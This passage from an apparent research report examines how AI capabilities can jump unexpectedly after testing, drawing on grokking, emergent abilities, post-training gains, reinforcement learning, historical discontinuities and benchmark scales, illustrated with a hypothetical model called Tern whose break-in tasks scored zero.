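Nanda and colleagues used these five frequencies to measure how much each earlier version of the network relied on the dial method. For one measure, they deleted everything except the five frequencies and checked how well the network still performed. For another, they deleted only those frequencies and checked its performance on the training sums. The second deletion should hardly affect a network that answers from memory.

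| Phase | Passes through the data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training sums by heart |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The dial method grew steadily, while training and test loss stayed flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and test loss suddenly fell |

The likely cause is weight decay, a common training setting that keeps pushing a network's parameters towards zero. The dial method works with smaller parameters than a memorised table, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the networks didn't grok without weight decay or something similar. But Power and colleagues' main example used none, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

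A tester at pass 5,000 couldn't have used these measures as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues got the five frequencies from the finished network and the tester wouldn't have known which ones to look for. They also say they have no general way to predict when the change will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, researchers still typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The review describes grokking as the setting where they have shown this most completely.

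One of the measures, the sum of the squared parameters, fell smoothly throughout circuit formation, and anyone could have tracked it without hindsight. But they couldn't have told from its fall whether the network was about to learn anything, let alone what.

### Grokking in larger models

Whether a network groks depends on details of its training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they did this by controlling the size of the network's parameters at the start of training.

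Network size also affects whether generalisation is delayed. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each took to generalise and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random data. Among networks large enough to learn the task, the smaller ones generalised before they could have memorised the division table, so there was no delay. Larger ones memorised faster, and above a certain size they consistently memorised first and generalised later.

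Song and Ye fitted formulas for both times and predicted from them that no network of any size would consistently grok division modulo primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, every size they tried failed to grok in at least one of ten runs. They don't treat 168 as an exact boundary, but this is one of the few forecasts about grokking that researchers have made from smaller cases and then checked.

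This result is a problem for a developer that relies on a previous model's history. Even if Tern's smaller predecessor learned every skill without a delay, Tern could learn some of the same skills late and suddenly just because it is larger. But these networks all have two layers and learn one kind of sum, so the result is only a reason for caution.

The most direct evidence about language models comes from Li, Fan and Zhou's *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters that saw its training data roughly once. At each checkpoint, they looked at which training examples the model had memorised and which benchmark questions it could answer after light fine-tuning. They found that the model memorised different groups of examples at different times and improved on related benchmark questions later, with no single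 moment at which the whole model grokked. The delay was longer for harder material, and mathematics and coding required more memorised data than common-sense questions.

If this is right, a benchmark average could rise gradually while individual skills appear abruptly, which is a problem for anyone worried about one particular skill. However, the abruptness may partly come from the method. Li and colleagues grouped the benchmark questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently, and any group chosen this way will show a rise at that checkpoint. They also concentrated on questions the model eventually got right, and ten checkpoints are too few to distinguish a sudden improvement from a fairly quick one.

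Their monitoring method may be more useful. OLMoE is a "mixture of experts" model, which passes each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. After the training loss had levelled off, the routes that different texts took through the model kept becoming more alike. This similarity correlated strongly with benchmark results and takes almost no compute to measure. Unlike the five frequencies, it can be measured without understanding a finished algorithm. But Li and colleagues identified memorised examples partly by comparing each checkpoint with the final one, which a developer in the middle of training doesn't have. Someone would need to show that the measure works without the final checkpoint.

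### All-or-nothing scoring

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps in ability are a "mirage". *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) summarises their argument as a claim that the jumps appear only when researchers use nonlinear or discontinuous scores.

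Suppose each of Tern's break-in tasks takes 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. If Tern gets each step right with probability *a*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *a*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

As per-step accuracy (left column) rises steadily, the success rate (right column) rises increasingly fast. One more percentage point of per-step accuracy adds about 0.3 points to the success rate at 80% accuracy, and about 8.4 points at 95%.

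This makes Tern's zero out of 100 less reassuring. A model with 80% accuracy per step would get that result 31% of the time. The 3% upper bound on Tern's success rate corresponds to about 84% accuracy per step, and the developer's 20% threshold corresponds to about 92%. The March test therefore did not rule out an error rate of 16% per step, and halving that to 8% would bring Tern to the threshold. The testers could have anticipated this if they had counted correct steps as well as completed break-ins.

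Whether an improvement counts as a capability jump depends on the previous trend, so the same improvement can be a jump on one scale and ordinary on another. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to use the scale that gives more warning. The improvement is equally dangerous on either scale, because the owner of a network cares whether the attacker gets in, and under these assumptions a model that gets 90% of the steps right is still usually harmless.

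The calculation also assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose instead that Tern gets 19 steps right 99% of the time and always fails the other one. Its average accuracy is 94%, yet it never completes a task. Raising the failing step to 99% would increase the average by only five points, to 99%, but would increase the success rate from zero to 82%. Testers would get very little warning of this jump from average step accuracy, so they would have to look at each step separately.

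The argument also doesn't explain grokking. The held-out loss in those experiments measures how close the model comes to the right answer, yet it stayed high for a long time and then fell abruptly. Nanda and colleagues found a smooth measure only by analyzing the network's internal workings. They also point out that language models' loss, averaged over ordinary text, falls smoothly as the models get larger, even when benchmark scores jump. That average is of little use for predicting which ability will appear next.

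*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* gives a different counterexample, a retrieval task that a model can't do at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This threshold exists regardless of how the task is scored. It is more relevant to Tern's successor than to Tern, because further training doesn't normally add layers.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. One kind of jump that remains can be seen when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points. Some runs acquire the ability and others don't, with few in between. The average over many runs may improve gradually, but a developer training one expensive model gets only one run.

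### Compute-equivalent gains

Cheap changes to a finished model have a longer record. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed post-training enhancements, meaning changes made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, tools or a scaffold. These had raised scores on many different benchmarks, and it is hard to compare ten points on a mathematics test with ten on a reading test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. In principle, one calculates it as follows:

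1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its score.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that would produce the new score without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

They ran no experiments, so they usually looked for a published case in which a small model with the enhancement beat a large one without it. Toolformer, for example, is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain on those questions is therefore equivalent to increasing training compute at least 20-fold. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

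| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 |
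| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT (training from human feedback) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

Epoch AI's summary of the study, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, puts the typical gain between 5 and 30, with one-time costs under 10% of pre-training and often under 0.1%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, so 0.1% would be $50,000, which a small company or a criminal group could afford. That figure excludes labour. In one project they surveyed, people labelled 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take over a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

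### Weaknesses of the measure

When no suitable pair of models existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If *R* times as much compute adds *x* points and the enhancement adds *y* points, then

compute-equivalent gain = *R*^(*y*/*x*)

In one case, using 200 times as much compute added 20 points on a mathematics benchmark, and a better way of checking answers added 8 points. The better checking was therefore equivalent to using about 8 times as much compute (200^(8/20)).

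This formula becomes unstable when extra compute improves scores only slightly. If ten times the compute adds 20 points, an enhancement that adds 20 points has a gain of 10. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same 20-point enhancement has a gain of 10,000. For the cleaned scientific papers combined with a vote among the model's answers, the formula gives 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1.2 million on another. Davidson and colleagues say that some of these estimates are implausibly high. They also explain that the measure stops making sense for tasks that a bare model can't do at all, such as browsing the web. A bare model can't do break-in tasks like Tern's either.

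Other errors come from the models available for comparison. Two of the 13 estimates, including Toolformer's, compare models from different families, which differ in more than compute. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning relied on PaLM-540B, a Google model undertrained for its size. A better-trained model of that size would have been harder to match, so the estimated gain is probably too high. Davidson and colleagues got much lower figures from a different set of models.

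InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 is based on how often people preferred its answers, which its developers had trained it to improve. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method looks best. These facts suggest that "5 to 30" is the gain from a successful enhancement on the kind of task it was designed for. An enhancement can also bring little gain on such a task. Toolformer, for example, did not get noticeably better at translation even though it had a translation tool.

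Multiplying the gains from several enhancements would quickly produce absurdly large numbers, so returns must diminish, but the survey had little data on how fast. DeepMind's AlphaCode project did report the score after each of six changes to a model that initially solved 6.7% of programming problems. The score went to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Three of the changes lowered it slightly, and the fourth change produced most of the improvement. Together, the six changes helped about as much as using six times the compute.

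The survey suggests that a late improvement of some size is likely for Tern, because people keep finding enhancements and most cost little. But we can't use it to estimate the probability of a 20-point gain in six months, because it covers only successes and doesn't track gains over time. The speedrun's list of records does track gains over time, but it also covers only successes.

Eli and Joel, working on risk assessments for SaferAI, later extended the survey, trying to add the missing dates and estimate how quickly compute-equivalent gains grow. They describe their results as "very rough estimates" and mainly conclude that the existing data are insufficient. They want experiments on how enhancements combine, and tests on dangerous abilities themselves so that forecasters can bypass compute-equivalent gains. This seems sensible, given how unstable the conversion is.

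The survey is also old for this field, and post-training has since become more important. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more computing power for initial training still helps.

### Reinforcement learning on 742 puzzles

Reinforcement learning has become one of the main techniques of this kind. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails.

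Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, studied this situation with puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a new programming language for the puzzles so that no model could have seen solutions in its training data. One family of puzzles had only 742 training problems and 100 test problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of them in 128 attempts.

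Training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, as expected. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Progress stopped after about 100 steps, but by then a very small share of attempts produced complete solutions. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

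The evaluation before training was unusually thorough. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed all 12,800, and the zero-failure formula puts the upper bound on its average success rate at about 0.02%. That bound was valid for the model at the time, but it could not be used to predict the effect of a few hundred steps of training. A second test 400 steps into the final stage would have found little improvement.

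The training also used little compute. At 48 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, the 450 flat steps involved about 346,000 attempts, or 29 passes through the 742 puzzles. If attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, though the true length could be quite different, training on all of them would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations by the rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use. Generating the attempts would add about a third. The total is less than 0.02% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

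Still, this result comes from one narrow family of artificial puzzles. In the team's other experiments, the training helped somewhat with harder versions of problems and with new combinations of familiar skills, but the models still did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution. No model, including GPT-5, solved the hardest Manufactoria puzzles in the team's initial tests. The result also depended on automatic checks that could give partial credit. A similar method might work for computer-security tasks, which often have natural intermediate goals, such as obtaining a password. For many other dangerous abilities, it is less clear what the intermediate goals would be.

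### New abilities or old ones

Sun and colleagues present their result as an answer to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which argues that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. That paper relies mainly on pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

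Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B. The original model solves A 5% of the time and B 3% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 45% |
| 128 | 99% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. One model in the programming experiments had trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps.

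Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern in mathematics, since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning. The researchers checked for this by reading solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school-level questions. The original model had solved 25 of these problems and gave at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

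If Yue and colleagues are right, testers can anticipate this kind of late gain by giving the model many attempts at each task before the training happens. Reinforcement learning could make the model reliable at tasks it solves once in a hundred attempts, so the gain belongs to *g*, the part of the formula that better testing can reveal. Tern had only one attempt per task, the least useful number for this purpose.

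Sun and colleagues' puzzles are a counterexample to the strongest version of this view, because 128 attempts gave no sign of the later improvement. The experiment can't rule out that the original model, Qwen3-4B, may have had a tiny chance of success, such as one in 100,000, which training merely increased. But Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually solve any problem, so their claim is meaningful only for realistic numbers of attempts. By that standard, Qwen3-4B didn't have the ability in any sense useful to a tester.

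The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on the training method. The models that Yue and colleagues studied learned from rewards for correct answers, a method that also stalled on the Manufactoria puzzles until partial credit got it started. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and expect that better exploration or longer training might do more. Sun and colleagues likewise say that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills when the problems are easier or the training set-up is weaker. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that controlling the order of the training problems can also take a model beyond its base model.

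Sun and colleagues' testers got no warning from counting complete solutions, but they might have got one from giving partial credit. The original model must have passed some test cases, or the first stage of training would have had nothing to reward. Passing some cases would be weak evidence by itself, since a program that accepts every robot passes every test where acceptance is correct. Testers would need intermediate goals that a model can't reach by accident.

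Yue and colleagues agree that distillation, in which a model trains on the answers of a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning. Davidson and colleagues' survey includes the example of Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of subjects, using an extra 2.5% of its original training compute. Gains from distillation are easier to anticipate because the teacher already exists and testers can measure its abilities. Distillation can't improve the strongest model, which has no better teacher. But for a weaker model with public weights, the current scores of stronger models may predict its abilities in six months better than its own current score.

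## How often jumps occur in long records of progress, and how soon they are noticed

Davidson and colleagues' survey covers only successful enhancements, so it can't show how often jumps occur. Estimating that requires a long record of one measure, such as the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, including the decades when little changed. The research group AI Impacts examined 38 such records from about 21 areas of technology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) to get a baseline for judging how likely AI is to improve suddenly.

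### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump by how early it arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and then an invention takes it to 800. The 200 extra units are worth 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly rate − years since the last value

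Measuring jumps in years makes it possible to compare telegraph cables with explosives. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. As AI Impacts (2019) points out, if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives in one day, the jump is zero under this method. A jump of zero would therefore give the developer of Tern little reassurance that progress won't be sudden.

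The answer also depends on the shape researchers assume for the earlier trend. The Great Eastern, a steamship far bigger than any before it, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. AI Impacts' researchers chose the shapes by judgement and reconsidered them with each new data point. They marked a jump as robust only if it seemed to them a clear departure from an established trend, which excludes many jumps in sparse or noisy data.

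| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 large robust jumps, since one event can move several measures. One of these events, the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, put message speed 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Another, the development of nuclear weapons, put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

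On average across the 38 trends, 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, and these accounted for 14% of all progress. In the 12 trends with at least one such jump, the averages were 4.9% of data points and 38% of progress. Someone who always predicted that the next data point would not be a large jump would therefore have been right nearly every time, but would have missed about a seventh of the progress.

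These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. It calls the result a "loose upper bound" on the frequency of jumps in similar trends. It also says it may have missed jumps in trends that it examined for only part of their history. Even setting aside how the trends were selected, with only ten events, chance alone leaves the rate uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

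The two AI records in the study contain no jump of even ten years. One is the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, though that trend had only two years of earlier data. The ten-year threshold matters because AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* marks a jump of just over five years in the chess record in 2007. The study would not count a cyber model that gained five years of progress in one release, though such a gain would alarm any developer.

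Jumps were also much more common in some kinds of measure than others. Of the 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, 11 had a jump of at least 100 years. None of the six trends that came closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day, had one. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that when many people are working to improve a measure, they have usually taken the easy gains already, whereas nobody may have been trying very hard to build the biggest possible ship. By the same logic, a jump would be less surprising in an obscure skill than in the programming scores that AI companies compete on.

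### A less selective sample

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each technology and judged that 19 had shown a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the definite or possible jumps big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those, or 4 of the 50 technologies, would pass AI Impacts' test for a large robust jump.

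For the technologies with a big jump, the jump came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. That suggests a yearly chance of a big jump of about 1% for a technology that will have one at some point, and about 0.1% for a technology picked at random. AI Impacts' average for large robust jumps is also about 0.1% a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Sempere's figure depends on his guess of one third.

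Sempere's method is quicker and more subjective, and he acknowledged that someone interested in jumps might see too many. Critics questioned several of the twelve. Powered flight started from nothing, so there was no trend to break. The "jump" in petroleum was in how much people used. The modern transistor was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and the cost of computing has no visible break at the time the transistor appeared. Another objection was that a broad entry such as robotics contains so many technologies that one of them is bound to have jumped, but Sempere found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones.

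The most important objection for Tern is that a 24% chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history is compatible with a very small chance in any particular six months.

One critic objected to the whole exercise because a historian who digs enough can nearly always find some number that rose smoothly before an invention, but this doesn't help people who weren't watching it. For example, large ships developed over centuries in Europe and still came as a shock elsewhere. The objection seems right, and it means that how sudden a jump is depends partly on who is measuring.

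### The arrival of reasoning models

AI has had one widely recognised change of pace in recent years. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures: Epoch's index of general capability, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete half the time), an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code.

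Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. To compare them, Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated. On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher, which means a one-off jump, and rises two to three times as fast.

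Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress jumped and then sped up or only sped up. Fitting the pair of lines also requires knowing that reasoning models are a separate group, which no forecaster knew in August 2024.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that the five-attempt limit and the lack of outside tools make this test unlike the tasks that recent training has focused on. It also says that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. A program can also check the results of break-in tasks like Tern's.

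Whether this was a cheap change in training or a large increase in spending matters for late-stage improvements. A cheap change could come from anyone without warning, while a developer usually knows when its own spending is about to rise. Epoch says that within the same few months, companies used more computation to run their models and much more reinforcement learning after the main training, and the models began to produce reasoning text. None of the four measures can separate the effects of these three changes.

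Other evidence is mixed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first full reasoning model within months, using less compute. Both suggest that much of the gain came from know-how, which is cheap once somebody has it. But Ho also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the practice environments that reinforcement learning needs, and that too few companies publish their post-training compute to establish a trend.

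The most likely answer is both. The original idea may have needed little compute to try, and companies then spent heavily to exploit it. In Tern's formula, the extra computation per answer belongs to *g*, since anyone could have bought more of it. The training method belonged to *m*, at least for outsiders, until the first reasoning models showed that it worked. A few months later, it became part of *g* for any company with the skill to copy it.

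### One scale for many benchmarks

Single benchmarks are poor instruments for detecting such changes because they run out of room. Early models score close to zero, and a few years later every new model scores close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assumed that each model *m* has a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D*, and that

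score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), and *α* describes how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once gives every model a value of *C*, even models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark.

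The table gives the fitted capabilities of four OpenAI models. The last two columns show the formula's results for two invented benchmarks, both with *α* = 3.

| Model | Capability | Score if difficulty is 2 | Score if difficulty is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 23% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 33% | 0.1% |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | 70% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | 88% | 1.7% |

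On the harder benchmark, o1 would score zero on a 100-task test more than half the time. A developer who used only that test could have seen GPT-4o and o1 both fail every task and concluded that little had changed, although the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Tern and its predecessor both scored zero on break-in tasks, and their scores on easier benchmarks could show whether Tern had also improved substantially.

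A single score such as *C* can't describe how well a model does on every task. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model could therefore improve sharply at break-ins while its *C* barely changed.

On this scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year overall. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line with one bend, the best-fitting date for the bend was April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. Over six months, the faster pace adds about 0.17 units more than the slower one, the same as the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

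April is several months before the first reasoning models. This may be because a line with a bend can't represent a sudden step. If capability stepped up in September and then rose faster, the best-fitting bend would come earlier so that the line could reach the new points. That would be consistent with Epoch's one-off jump, though a date estimated from so few leading models is uncertain anyway.

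The scale also lets us measure the arrival of reasoning models in AI Impacts' unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has a capability of 1.81. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, followed about three months later and has 2.16. At 0.352 units a year, that gain is worth about a year of progress, so o1-mini came about nine months early. Measured against the slower rate from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it came nearly two years early. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, even though the change was widely noticed in the field.

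### Detecting an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method would detect a future acceleration. They simulated a decade of AI progress, with 30 benchmarks and a few dozen new models a year, and gave each model scores on a quarter of the benchmarks. Capabilities rose steadily until a chosen date, then at least twice as fast. The method used only the benchmark scores to estimate capabilities, find the date when their growth rate changed, and compare the slopes before and after it. It reported an acceleration if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one.

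With moderate noise in the data, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the standard level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, making the acceleration larger barely shortened detection time.

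The method also reported accelerations that hadn't happened. In simulations with a constant pace, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled its pace, and suppose the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm should then raise the developer's estimate only to about 23%:

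0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38) = 0.23

Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide when to investigate further, and say its results need support from other evidence. They call it ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential testing, which allows for repeated checks. A developer who reran the present method every month would be peeking, like the website owners in Johari and colleagues' examples.

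The absence of an alarm doesn't rule out a jump either. The break in 2024 had a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so the method would have missed the one acceleration that most people agree took place. Lowering the threshold would catch it but cause more false alarms. The simulations also contained only changes of slope. Tern's developer is worried about something closer to a single step up, after which progress continues at its old pace, and nobody has measured how quickly the method would find one.

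Two to three months is also a best case in practice. It assumes that new models come out steadily and that somebody promptly tests them on many benchmarks. The actual acceleration took longer to establish. METR identified a possible break in its time horizons in 2025, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four. Epoch published its comparison of four measures in April 2026, about a year and a half after the first reasoning models. All this work relies on models that outsiders can test, so it can't detect a jump inside a company before release.

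Even so, a three-month warning would be useful to a developer who tests every six months. It would be a good reason to hold the September test early, though it would give no information about Tern itself.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

The records so far show how capability changes over time, whatever the cause. When a developer can't afford much more computing power for a model, the relevant part is the gain from better methods, which researchers usually express as a yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

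Ho and colleagues estimate this from their scale. They assume that

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is the compute used in training, *k* is the value of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average is 0.168. They then found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A rise of that size lets a developer reach the same *C* with less compute, by a factor of

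exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate ranges from 1 (no improvement) to 50, and most of that uncertainty comes from *k*. The first two Llama generations give yearly factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues don't know why.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. For each capability level, it tracks the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate of improvement for 2023 to 2025 was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60. These rates measure "catch-up" progress, the decline in the compute needed to do what some model has already done. A company that is catching up can learn from the leader's published work and outputs. The post's forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

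*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, argues that most such numbers mislead. Apart from the Transformer, the network design that language models have used since about 2018, it credits improvements in the core learning algorithm with less than a factor of 10 over the whole period, or about 30% a year. It attributes much of the rest to better data and to engineering for particular chips, which can yield only limited gains. As a check, it takes a recent small model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at one six-hundredth of the training cost. It suggests that this 600-fold reduction might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data. Excluding hardware, that is a factor of 100 in seven years, or a little under 2 a year.

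The post excludes reasoning training from "efficiency", although it describes such training as important. A commenter objected that it should be included because a small model with reasoning training can match a much larger model that lacks it. For a developer worried about late gains, the commenter is right, because reasoning training is the sort of change that can come after a test. Another commenter listed many techniques used in recent Chinese models that the post's main source did not cover.

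*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, examines the sources of gains in training efficiency, which an earlier estimate put at a factor of 22,000 in total from 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from a small model to see how much each contributed. The ones they tested explained less than a factor of 10, and they estimate that others contributed less than another factor of 10. Much of the remaining gain seems to come from innovations that help more as training compute grows. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older type of network it replaced in one very small training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. Nearly all of the total gain came from the Transformer and from a later correction to the balance between model size and data.

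Two ideas in eleven years were responsible for most of the gain, but much of it appeared gradually, as companies spent more on training, rather than in a jump. A breakthrough may look modest at the scale where somebody first tries it and become very valuable at larger scales, so a developer can also get a large late gain by applying an old idea to a bigger training run.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Factor over six months |
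|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithms | About 1.3 | 1.1 |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Fixed data and model size | About 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.4 |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) | 3.2 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16 to 60 | 4 to 8 |

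The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Most of them also concern a new model trained from scratch with better methods. Tern is already finished, so only post-training and better use can improve it cheaply, and Ho says none of the published estimates he reviewed fully captures post-training. The figures are therefore a better guide to what a competitor could build by September than to what Tern could become. They are also yearly averages, and an average factor of 6 could come from steady monthly gains or from one large gain every other year.

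### Applying the base rate to Tern

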